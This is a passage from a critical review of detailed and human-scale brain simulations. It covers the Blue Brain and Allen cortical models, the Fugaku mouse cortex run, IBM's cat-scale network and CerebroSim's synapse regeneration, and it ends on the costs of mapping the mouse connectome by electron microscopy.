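Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, give a full account of the method. They worked at the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005. Their model covers most of the rat's primary somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch. They built it in five steps:

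1. Reconstruct cells. Experimenters stain neurons in slices of brain and trace their branches in three dimensions. The team had 1,017 of these reconstructions, which they sorted into 60 types by shape.
2. Fit the electrical properties. Experimenters inject standard currents into real cells and record the voltage. An algorithm then tries out different densities of ion channels in the model cell until its spikes have about the right shape and timing. The team did this for a subset of cells and copied the results to others of the same electrical type.
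3. Place the cells. Software fills a digital atlas of the region with copies and slight variants of the traced cells, at the density estimated for each layer.
4. Generate connections. Wherever an axon passes close enough to a dendrite, a synapse could form, and the software keeps some of these contacts and discards the rest. For connections between subregions, it uses data on which areas send axons where, and to which layers.
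5. Set the strength of the synapses. The team took 50 pairs of connected model neurons, made the first cell of each pair fire 35 times and measured the response in the second. They adjusted the synapses until the average response and its variability matched recordings from real pairs. For connections that nobody had recorded, they used averages from similar ones.

The team then ran the model and compared it with recordings from animals. This comparison is more convincing if nobody used the recordings to set up the model, so Isbister and colleagues try not to change a quantity once they have fitted it at a lower level. If the network fires too much, for example, they don't weaken its synapses to compensate. They made at least one exception, for a pathway into layer 5 from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. They made this pathway stronger than their usual rule gives because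 of the firing rates this produced.

Because data are so scarce, the team also tested the synapses against the same recordings they had used to set them. The reported correlation of 0.99 across 27 kinds of connection therefore shows little more than that the fitting worked. The team also filled gaps in the data on young rats with measurements from mice and adult rats, and applied data from two subregions to all eight. Mixing sources like this is normal in the field. According to Isbister and colleagues, all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits in a recent review do so in some way.

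### The 2015 rat model and its critics

Markram and colleagues presented the first large model made this way in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). It represents 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, with about 31,000 neurons of 207 kinds. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* explains that the software started from the places where axons and dendrites touch, then applied measured limits on the number of synapses per connection and the density of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form. This gave 8 million connections and 37 million synapses, or about 1,200 synapses per neuron.

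According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Building a Digital Piece of Brain*, the simulations reproduced a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals "without parameter tuning". The network's neurons could also switch sharply between firing together and firing independently. If a model assembled from separately measured parts behaves like living tissue, that is some evidence that the parts and the wiring rules are roughly right.

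Other studies used the model as a substitute for tissue. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* joined seven copies of the model into a mosaic to simulate camera images of cortex stained with a voltage-sensitive dye. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* studied cliques, groups in which every neuron is connected to every other, by comparing the model's wiring with random networks of the same size and connection probability.

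Critics argued that the approach was premature because most of the detail was extrapolated from very little data. The shortage of synapses supports this criticism. The simulated block had 1,200 per neuron, about an eighth of the number in real cortex, largely because it was cut off from the rest of the brain. Isbister and colleagues reply that discoveries come so fast that a model combining many kinds of data will always be out of date, so they publish the model along with its known weaknesses and the tools to improve it. They followed up with better neuron models, whose fitted properties transferred to other cells five times as well, and they report that the new network's activity is more accurate than that of the 2015 model. This is a good defence of the method, but it also implies that the 2015 model was further from living cortex.

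Critics also worried that a model with so many adjustable parameters could match an experiment's results for the wrong reasons. Setting each parameter at the lowest possible biological level reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the team estimated many parameters from similar cells or other species.

Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, argue that the right amount of detail in a simulation depends on what it has to explain. They consider detailed simulation indispensable for questions about dendrites and spike timing, but too slow and hard to fit for studies that must test many parameter values. Markram's plan to build a brain from the bottom up divided his colleagues in the Human Brain Project, a European programme he helped to found. Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, described that programme's approach as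 much broader than Markram's, and Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, stressed that the two projects were very different in scope.

### The larger rat model

The 2026 model has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, which makes it about 140 times as large as the 2015 one. When the team first ran it, nothing happened. Neurons in this region get much of their input from the rest of the brain, and Isbister and colleagues estimated that the model lacked about twice as many synapses as it contained. They replaced the missing input with a randomly varying conductance *g* at each cell body:

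$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g - g_0}{\tau} + \sqrt{D}\,\chi(t)$$

Here *g*<sub>0</sub> is the average conductance, *τ* sets how quickly *g* returns to that average, *χ* is random noise, and *D* determines the size of the fluctuations. A higher conductance brings the cell closer to its threshold, as if more excitatory synapses were active.

The right average conductance to inject differs between layers and between excitatory and inhibitory cells, and changing it for one population affects the others. To find suitable values, the team first disconnected all the neurons and measured how the injected conductance changed their firing. They then reconnected the network, fitted a curve relating the disconnected firing rates to the connected ones and used it to choose better values. Five rounds of ten short simulations were enough. This leaves ten free parameters: an input strength for each of nine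 populations and one number for how noisy the input is. Populations missing more synapses needed more input, which suggests that the noise is a reasonable substitute for those synapses.

Ten is a small number for a model with billions of synapses, but the team also had to make other choices, including how active the network should be. Electrodes pick up large, active neurons more easily than quiet ones, so recordings overestimate average firing rates by an unknown amount. The team therefore tried targets from 10 to 100 percent of the recorded rates.

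They then simulated the flick of a whisker by sending recorded patterns of thalamic spikes into a small piece of the model. Of 72 combinations of settings, 21 passed their tests for how quickly each layer should respond and recover. In those runs, most responses matched the recordings to within a few milliseconds, although inhibitory cells in layer 4 responded too late. Realistic responses occurred mainly at 10 to 50 percent of the recorded firing rates. The builders had left the true rates open, and this range is plausible because other evidence puts them at 10 to 30 percent of the recorded ones.

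With the settings fixed, the team repeated three published experiments:

- In the first, experimenters had silenced excitatory cells in layer 4 of mouse cortex with light, which weakened the response of layer 2/3 to whisker movement. The model showed the same effect. The team then removed only the direct connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3, which nobody can do in an animal, and found almost the same result. This suggests that layer 4 strengthens the response directly and not by way of inhibitory cells.
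- In the second, experimenters had activated inhibitory cells in the visual cortex of mice while showing them patterns of varying contrast. The model reproduced the main changes in how neurons responded to contrast. But this is weaker evidence, because the team chose the strength of the visual input from 45 options partly to resemble the original responses. In addition, one class of inhibitory cell that responded reliably to contrast in the mice did not do so in the model.
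- In the third, signals from ten excitatory cells in a slice had been enough to affect inhibitory cells measurably. The model showed little effect with ten cells and a clear one with a thousand. Isbister and colleagues had expected a difference because they simulated a living brain instead of a slice, so this result is a prediction that still needs a test.

The wiring rule failed a more direct test. Electron microscope images of mouse cortex show that some inhibitory cells strongly prefer particular targets, such as the area around the cell body or other inhibitory cells. In a companion paper on the model's anatomy, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) found that discarding contacts between axons and dendrites without regard to cell type cannot produce these preferences. When the team rewired the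 model to include them, they had to recalibrate the outside input. Responses to whisker stimulation became much stronger in layer 2/3 and slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6. A model wired mainly by which cells are close together can therefore have the right amount of wiring but still simulate the circuit's behavior inaccurately.

The full model also has a narrow range of stable activity. With target firing rates set to 30 percent of those recorded, it produced bursts that spread across the whole network. The team interprets this as a prediction that real cortex cannot sustain higher rates, but an error in the model's connections could also cause the bursts. *eLife*, which published the paper, rated its importance "valuable", the fourth-highest of five grades, and the strength of its evidence "solid", the fourth-highest of six.

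Most of these experiments used a piece of the model with 210,000 neurons or fewer, partly because of how much computing larger simulations need. Bossard and colleagues report that simulating ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of the same brain area takes about six days on a cluster with 120 processors. That is about 860 times slower than real time, so simulating a day would take more than two years.

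### The Allen Institute's mouse visual cortex

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, builds similar models of the mouse cortex. Its model of the primary visual cortex, which Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, has 230,924 neurons. About 52,000 in the centre are multicompartment neurons. The rest are point neurons that surround the centre and supply realistic input to the cells at its edges.

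Isbister and colleagues point out that the Allen model delivers outside input through synapses on the dendrites, which is closer to the anatomy than injecting it at the cell body. But unlike the Blue Brain team, the Allen team tuned the strength of the internal connections until the neurons fired at the recorded rates. A match with those rates is therefore partly built in, and responses that the team did not tune provide a more informative test of the model.

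Billeh and colleagues also built a version with the same wiring in which every neuron was a point neuron. For the questions they studied, the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. An earlier Allen model of 45,000 neurons in one layer had provided similar evidence. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* reports that the rules for which neurons connect, and how strongly, were critical to matching the recordings. An extremely simplified version of the model still did reasonably well on many measures, though its numerical agreement with experiments was worse. These results matter for AI because point neurons take far less computation to run and are easier to build into a chip.

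Detailed neurons are worth the extra computation for other questions. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* used the Allen model to explain electrical signals recorded outside the neurons in 58 mice. These signals come from current flowing into and out of the branches of many cells, so a point neuron cannot produce them without extra assumptions. Changing the strength of the synapses altered firing rates but had little effect on the pattern of currents, while moving synapses along the dendrites altered the currents but had little effect on firing rates. A model can therefore have the right firing rates even if its synapses are in the wrong places.

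Other groups have included more of the brain's chemistry. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a model of mouse motor cortex with over 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. The model receives input from seven other brain regions and responds to noradrenaline, a chemical linked to alertness. It predicted how activity changes between rest and movement, and when a drug blocks noradrenaline receptors.

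### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. It ran on 145,728 of the Fugaku supercomputer's 158,976 nodes. According to the Allen Institute, the data came from its database of individually measured cells and its atlas of connections between brain areas. The atlas shows which areas send axons to which others, but it doesn't show which individual neurons are connected.

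Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. He added that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than biology, even when they are much smaller. At that 32-second rate, simulating a day would still occupy almost all of Fugaku for about a month.

The neurons are less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. The University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025) lists 15 types of ion channel. But the developers of the simulation software, Neulite, say the run used the "perisomatic" neuron model, the Allen Institute's term for a model in which the voltage-dependent channels are at the cell body and the dendrites are passive. Passive dendrites weaken and delay signals travelling to the cell body, so the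 position of a synapse matters, but they cannot generate their own spikes as some real dendrites do.

Arithmetic probably didn't limit the speed. Each node handled only about 62 neurons. Assuming 300 compartments per neuron, 10,000 steps a second and the 69 operations per compartment used in the estimates above, the neurons need about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations for each simulated second. Fugaku can perform these in about five milliseconds at full speed. Most of the 32 seconds must have gone to less efficient work, such as fetching data from memory, exchanging spikes and waiting for the slowest nodes.

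The model also has too few synapses. Dividing 26 billion by 9 million gives about 2,900 per neuron, similar to the other recent models.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat somatosensory cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | 1,200 |
| Mouse motor cortex | 10,000 | 30 million | 3,000 |
| Rat somatosensory cortex, 2026 | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | 3,100 |
| Whole mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |

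The real mouse neocortex has an estimated 64 to 89 billion synapses, or about 7,000 to 10,000 for each of its 9 million neurons. The Fugaku model therefore has roughly 30 to 40 percent of the biological number. In the rat models, the absence of the surrounding brain can explain much of the shortfall. It explains less in a model of the whole cortex, because most synapses in the cortex come from other cortical neurons.

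Making the remaining synapses stronger can restore a neuron's average input, but it also makes that input more variable. If a neuron receives input from *N* independent synapses of strength *w*, its average input is proportional to *Nw* and the variance to *Nw*<sup>2</sup>. With a third as many synapses, each has to be three times as strong to keep the average the same, and the variance then triples. Fluctuations in input often determine when a cortical neuron fires, so the model could get spike timing wrong even if its average activity is right.

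The simulation also leaves out plasticity, so its synaptic weights are frozen. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks very detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave. It does not include the thalamus, the cerebellum or any other part of the brain outside the cortex. Those parts hold about 60 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and some are important for movement and for learning from rewards.

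The Allen Institute's announcement went much further, suggesting that researchers could now use the model to study how Alzheimer's disease spreads or how seizures develop. But the activity it showed was that of a cortex at rest, and it described no comparison with recordings from mice. Arkhipov cautioned that a model which runs on a supercomputer is not necessarily "complete or accurate", and that realism would take much more data and model building. The run is good evidence that computers can handle a detailed model of this size. Arkhipov also expects a model of a monkey brain, with 6 billion neurons, to fit on Fugaku, but that would put about 38,000 neurons on each node instead of 62, so it would probably run much more slowly.

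### What the models have taught

Neuroscience has gained most from the smaller models, because researchers could run them many times and compare them with experiments. Researchers have used them to show that wiring rules can matter more than the detail of individual neurons for matching firing rates, and that the position of synapses affects electrical signals outside the cell. They have also used them to check their instruments. Because the true activity of every simulated neuron is known, a team can place a virtual electrode in the model and measure how many spikes it misses or assigns to the wrong cell. Isbister and colleagues used this method to support their estimate that real firing rates are about 30 percent of those recorded.

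Discoveries about how the cortex computes are rarer. The finding about layer 4 is a useful hypothesis about one pathway. Isbister and colleagues also found that neurons belonging to many large cliques strongly influenced how active each layer was, and they list ways to test this and their other predictions in animals. None of these results explains how the cortex recognises an object or learns a skill.

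These simulations have so far contributed little to AI. No study of these models reports a learning algorithm or chip design derived from one. The closest link is Beniaguev and colleagues' work on how many artificial units it takes to imitate a pyramidal cell, which needed a detailed model of only one neuron. In the Fugaku project, existing chip design helped the simulation instead. Neulite's developers made their simulator faster by using instructions that Fugaku's processors already had for performing the same operation on many numbers at once.

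There are two main reasons for this. Researchers usually run these models with fixed synapses, so they cannot observe learning, although one follow-up study used the larger rat model to investigate plasticity. The models also have no task to perform. To learn which features of the cortex make it efficient, an engineer would need to remove them one at a time and see whether performance falls, but a simulated cortex that only responds to whisker flicks or sits at rest has no performance to measure.

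## Simulations that match a brain in neuron count only

Supercomputer teams have also simulated far larger networks by modeling each neuron as a point and assigning its connections at random according to a few rules. These models need very little biological data, so teams can enlarge them until the computer runs out of memory. The largest now have as many neurons as a human brain.

### IBM's mouse, rat and cat models

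A team at IBM led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha was running networks of this kind by December 2006. Their simulator, C2, had clock-driven neurons and event-driven synapses. The first model that Modha (2007) reported had as many neurons as one hemisphere of a mouse cortex. A full mouse-scale model followed, with 16 million neurons and 128 billion synapses. *FAQs and Summary* (Modha, 2007) describes the rat-scale model that came next, and *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) lists the machines used.

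| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a mouse cortex, 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 terabyte | 10 |
| Rat-scale, 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 terabytes | 9 |
| 1 percent of human, 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 terabytes | 100 to 1,000 |
| Cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 147,456 | 144 terabytes | 643 |

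The single figures in the last column assume that each neuron spikes once a second on average. More spikes take more time to compute, so at 4 spikes a second the rat-scale model would need about 36 seconds of computing for each simulated second. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009), which describes the cat-scale work, also reports a much faster network of 0.9 billion neurons that needed 83 seconds for each simulated second. The 2009 models were slower than the earlier ones partly because they used a time step of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

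In the rat-scale model, spikes took 1 to 20 milliseconds to arrive, and synapses changed strength through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Each neuron had about 8,000 synapses. The Fugaku model of the mouse cortex, which came 18 years later, has fixed weights and 2,900 synapses per neuron, so the rat-scale model was closer to biology in both respects. But its wiring was a random graph, and its neurons had no branches. For the cat-scale model, the team added a thalamus and took the wiring statistics from studies of cat cortex.

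The team then gave the cat-scale model a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched the activity spread through its layers. Modha reported that the spread looked very similar to recordings from real brains, and that the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. He added that the network was not learning the logo. On his website, he wrote that the cat-scale model "does not chase the rat" and that the rat-scale model was not a rat brain.

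### The dispute of 2009

The cat-scale run won the 2009 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Within days, Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project also used an IBM Blue Gene computer, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the work a scam and copied reporters. According to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he wrote that it was "no big deal to simulate a billion points interacting" on a big enough computer. He objected that IBM's neurons lacked the branches and ion channels of real ones.

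IBM's own figures partly support him. From the first model to the last, the number of synapses grew about 170-fold while the computer's memory grew 144-fold, so most of the models' increase in size came from using bigger computers.

Markram was less fair about how hard such a machine is to use. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) quotes Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a team competing with IBM, who doubted that other brain simulators could handle 147,000 processors. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent between processors. In Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, an official at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which owned the machine, explains that the run also helped to test the new computer's hardware and software, because it used every node and all the memory.

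The best argument for the work is that it could help engineers design chips. IBM was developing a brain-inspired chip for SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Modha explained that engineers could replace C2's standard neurons with models of the planned hardware neurons and compare designs before building any. A large simulation can help improve hardware in this way without resembling a brain, so its usefulness for chip design is little evidence that simulating a brain reveals how brains work.

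Markram's criticism also applied to his own project. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* points out that both teams' simulations resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat, since neither had senses or could move anything. *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, objects that Markram had no clear criterion of success, since anybody can solve a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like. Adding detail to the neurons doesn't answer that objection unless somebody can measure whether it brings the model closer to a real brain.

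### Networks the size of a human brain

In 2013, a team used Japan's K computer to simulate a network that RIKEN (2013), the institute that hosted the machine, described as 1 percent of the human brain's network. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, predicted that exascale computers, which perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, would be able to simulate the whole brain, down to individual neurons and synapses. He hoped these machines would exist within a decade. Three groups have since worked at or towards the scale of the whole human brain.

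*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) describes the Fudan University network of 86 billion neurons. It reports real-time factors of 65 at a firing rate of about 7 spikes a second, 78.8 at 15 and 118.8 at 30. The figure of 120 that others quote therefore applies only to the highest of these rates, which is very high for a brain. Raising the rate from 7 to 30 roughly quadruples the number of spikes but less than doubles the computing time, so much of that time must go to work the computer does regardless of how many neurons fire.

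The team started with brain scans of one of the authors and divided the brain into about 24,000 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. They set the number of neurons in each voxel by its volume of grey matter, with an average of 3.6 million, and used a scan of the brain's fibre tracts to set the probability of connections between voxels. All finer detail was random. Neurons in the cerebellum received an average of 100 inputs, and those elsewhere 1,000. These averages give a total of 24 trillion synapses, about half the 47.8 trillion the team reports, perhaps because they counted two types of receptor at each connection.

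Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. At rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the team kept adjusting the synaptic strengths to follow the recording. They made those adjustments in a smaller network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then used the resulting settings in larger networks. They found that the signals were highly consistent across network sizes, so this test cannot show that a model needs 86 billion neurons.

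In a second, harder test, the volunteer rated 30 pictures for pleasantness, and the team used the model's activity to predict the ratings. The predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. But instead of the pictures, the team gave the model currents fitted to the recorded activity of the volunteer's own visual cortex, so some of the information about the ratings may have come from the recording rather than the model's computation.

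Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, praise the run as a computing milestone and expect biological complexity to become a bigger problem than size. They argue that if modellers add learning and dendrites, neurons may need more computation than synapses. They also want simulations to run much faster than real time, because many disorders develop over weeks or months.

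Diesmann now works at Germany's Jülich Research Centre, where his group plans to use JUPITER, Europe's exascale computer. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* and estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. This estimate is an extrapolation, although Tangermann treats it as a demonstration in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*. To predict memory use on large machines, Golosio's team had four graphics processors each build their share of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest, without simulating any activity.

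The largest network actually run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. That is slightly more neurons than a rat brain has, with a realistic 11,250 synapses each, although the wiring was again random. The paper plots this network's real-time factor on a chart, and its text gives a factor of about 15 for a smaller model of the macaque visual cortex with 4.1 million neurons.

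This software stores every synapse individually, so the run is a check on the memory estimates above. Each processor held 2.53 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes of memory. At that density, a mouse brain with 100 billion synapses would need about 40 processors, which is consistent with the 20 to 40 H100s calculated earlier.

The largest run so far is CerebroSim (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, September 2026), which simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, an exascale computer in Shenzhen. When the team enlarged the model and the machine together from 144 nodes to 18,432, arithmetic per second rose 116-fold on 128 times as many nodes, an efficiency of 91 percent. The full run sustained 24.44 petaflops (24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s), about 1 percent of the nodes' peak, which again suggests that arithmetic is not the limit.

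Feng and colleagues report that the computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered. Without a real-time factor, readers can't tell whether CerebroSim is faster or slower than the Fudan network. Feng and colleagues also compare the model very little with biology. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version and describe the differences, but don't compare either version with human recordings. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking networks and functional MRI.

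### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

At 16 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would fill 1.6 petabytes. The nodes that CerebroSim used have 1.2 petabytes of fast memory and 9.4 petabytes of slower memory. Feng and colleagues reduced the memory they needed in two ways.

When a spike arrives, a processor uses an index to look up which of its neurons should receive it. In a standard simulator, this index has an entry for every neuron in the whole brain, but most entries are empty because each neuron connects to only a few thousand others. The first saving came from deleting the empty entries, which cut memory use to 65.0 percent of the baseline.

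The second saving came from not storing the synapses at all, and it brought memory use down to 21.8 percent. It relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. When a neuron fires, the program does the following:

1. It calculates a seed from the neuron's identification number, the group of connections involved and a seed for the whole run.
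2. It uses the generator to produce the neuron's list of targets, with the strength and delay of each synapse.
3. It delivers the spike and discards the list.

The next time the neuron fires, the program regenerates the same list. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation saved memory in a similar way. Feng and colleagues measured their memory savings on 144 nodes, using 0.78 percent of the model's brain regions, and found that regenerating the list took almost no extra time.

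Like Izhikevich's method, this one cannot reproduce a measured connectome. A 64-bit seed, for instance, has about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, but there are about 10<sup>72</sup> ways to choose ten targets from the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. The chance that any seed reproduces the measured targets of even one neuron is therefore negligible. A modeller could generate wiring from a rule fitted to the connectome's averages, but this would lose the individual connections, which are the reason for measuring a connectome.

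Learning causes a similar problem because the seed gives only a synapse's original strength. Once experience changes that strength, the program has to store the new value or replay everything that changed it. If learning alters only the strengths, the program can still regenerate the list of targets instead of storing it. If neurons also grow and prune synapses, it has to store the changes to the list too. CerebroSim avoids this by keeping its synapses fixed. Feng and colleagues explain that too little is known about plasticity to set its parameters across a whole brain.

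A mouse brain is small enough to simulate without the method. Even with plastic synapses, the simulation takes about 3.2 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of six LineShine nodes. Researchers simulating a rodent can therefore store every synapse, whether measured or learned. Memory limits are a reason to use random, fixed wiring mainly at human scale.

### Why spikes suit supercomputers badly

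Each spike carries very little information, but a computer may have to send it to thousands of processors. CerebroSim runs 16 processes on each node, with about 290,000 neurons in each process. If each neuron fires once a second, only about 29 fire in a 0.1-millisecond step, and their targets are scattered across the machine. The simulation therefore sends a huge number of tiny messages. The average message is 357 bytes and goes to about 19,000 other processes.

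Supercomputer networks are most efficient with large messages, because every message has a fixed overhead. Feng and colleagues estimate that links approach full speed at 4 to 8 kilobytes per message. If the target is 8 kilobytes, a 357-byte message uses only 4.4 percent of a link's capacity. On LineShine, those 357 bytes take about 14 nanoseconds to pass through one 200-gigabit connection, while the delay between neighbouring points in the network is 1,070 nanoseconds. Adding nodes makes this worse, because each node then has fewer neurons and sends shorter messages.

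One common solution is to send every spike to every process and let each discard the ones it doesn't use. This makes the traffic regular but wastes time on sorting. CerebroSim uses relays instead. A process bundles all the spikes going in the same direction and sends them to an intermediate process, which sorts them and forwards them in new bundles.

The program also makes use of the time real spikes take to travel. The average delay in the model is about 76 steps, so most spikes don't have to arrive immediately. The program sends the urgent ones first and the rest while the processors are calculating. Together, these changes made the whole simulation 59 to 262 percent faster than the common method.

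Other teams have had to solve the same problem. IBM was already bundling messages in 2007. Lu and colleagues placed neurons that communicate often on the same processor where possible, and routed traffic between groups of processors through a bridge. Together, these changes cut the heaviest traffic by up to half. Golosio and colleagues consider communication between nodes the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. These techniques are useful for other irregular problems, but they compensate for the design of supercomputers and don't come from discoveries about the brain.

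### Whether size matters in itself

Diesmann told New Scientist, in remarks that Tangermann quotes, that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, some features of a brain would appear only in a full-size model.

Neuron count matters for a statistical reason, because shrinking a network can distort its activity. If every neuron receives *K* inputs chosen at random from a network of *N* neurons, any two neurons share, on average, a fraction *K/N* of their inputs. With 10,000 inputs each, two neurons in a network of 100,000 share 10 percent, which makes them fire together more than they would in a full-size network. In a network of 10 million, about the size of a mouse cortex, they share only 0.1 percent. A modeller can avoid the problem in a small network by using fewer, stronger synapses, but the input then fluctuates too much, as it may in the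 Fugaku model. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so they share more inputs than this calculation suggests.

This is an argument for building models at full size, and a mouse brain is large enough for it to apply. It doesn't show that a full-size model will do anything interesting. In the Fudan team's results, networks of very different sizes gave similar functional MRI signals, which suggests that size may matter little for some measurements. But functional MRI is too coarse to reveal most differences between circuits.

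Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who helped to develop synapse regeneration for graphics processors, replied to Diesmann that researchers can make brain-size simulations but can't simulate the brain itself. The evidence favours Nowotny. These runs show that current computers can store and update as many point neurons and synapses as a human brain has, and that a rodent-size network needs only a small part of such a machine. They don't test whether the neurons are connected correctly, whether point neurons are detailed enough or whether the network could learn a task. Changing CerebroSim's seed would give almost every neuron different connections but leave the model's speed and efficiency about the same.

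## How the wiring of a mouse brain is mapped and what it costs

Modellers need a connectome to replace random connections with real ones. Nobody has made one for a whole mouse brain, which is 400 to 500 times as large as the largest piece anyone has densely mapped. Microscopes could image the rest within a few years if somebody paid for enough of them. Proofreading would cost far more than the imaging, at least by the best-known estimate, and most of the recent progress has been in proofreading.

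### From tissue to wiring map

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all existing connectomes. Before imaging, a technician fixes the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, stains it with heavy metals so that cell membranes look dark in the images, and hardens it in resin. Technicians could once stain only small pieces of tissue evenly. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) report in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that newer methods can stain a whole mouse brain.

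A machine with a diamond knife then cuts the block into slices about 40 nanometres thick and collects them on tape. The thinnest axons are not much wider than that, so if a few slices in a row tear or go missing, it can be impossible to match the axons on either side of the gap. One tape-collecting machine cuts more than 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre. Collins and colleagues calculate that it would take 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. Wider knives would shorten this time. Another option is to cut much thicker slices, which are easier to handle, and shave them down with an ion beam between images.

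The microscope photographs each slice in tiles. In a typical dataset, each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, measures 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres. The table shows the speeds of three kinds of microscope, based on figures that Collins and colleagues compiled for a 500-cubic-millimetre brain.

| Microscope | Price | Time for 1 mm³, one microscope | Time for a mouse brain, $100 million of microscopes |
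|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, 2020 | $250,000 | 36 months | 3.75 years (400 microscopes) |
| Scanning, with 61 beams, 2024 | $4 million | 10.5 months | 17.5 years (25 microscopes) |
| Transmission, with a steerable beam, 2024 | $500,000 | 3.3 months | 0.7 years (200 microscopes) |

The steerable beam covers nine tiles before the machine has to move the sample. The figures are projections that assume the microscopes never stop. If the microscopes run 65 percent of the time, as their designers expect, imaging the whole brain would take about a year.

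Software may reduce imaging time further. *ZoomSEM* (2026) describes a neural network that turns coarse images into sharp ones. Sampling 16 times more coarsely in both directions takes 256 times fewer measurements, which could make imaging nearly 30 times faster after overheads. When the researchers compared the restored images with real high-resolution ones, the restored images showed synapses and the vesicles inside them accurately. But the network fills in detail that the microscope did not record, so researchers would have to check that it doesn't add or erase thin connections in tissue unlike its training data.

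At one byte per voxel, images of a cubic millimetre of brain fill 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes), and images of a whole mouse brain would fill about 800 petabytes. Hard disks for one copy would cost about $9 million at the 2023 price of $11 a terabyte. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, estimates that keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. Compression should reduce these costs. Collins and colleagues cite an algorithm that shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace.

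Next, software aligns the images by shifting and warping each one until its cells match those in the neighbouring slices. If a team has cut the tissue into slabs, some material is missing at the edges. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* explains how Google researchers used a generative model to fill these gaps in a fruit fly brain, so that later programs could treat the tissue as continuous.

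Other software then traces the neurons. In one common method, a neural network estimates how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels is to belong to the same cell, and a second program uses these estimates to group the voxels. Google's flood-filling networks instead start at one point inside a neuron and fill outward until they reach its membrane.

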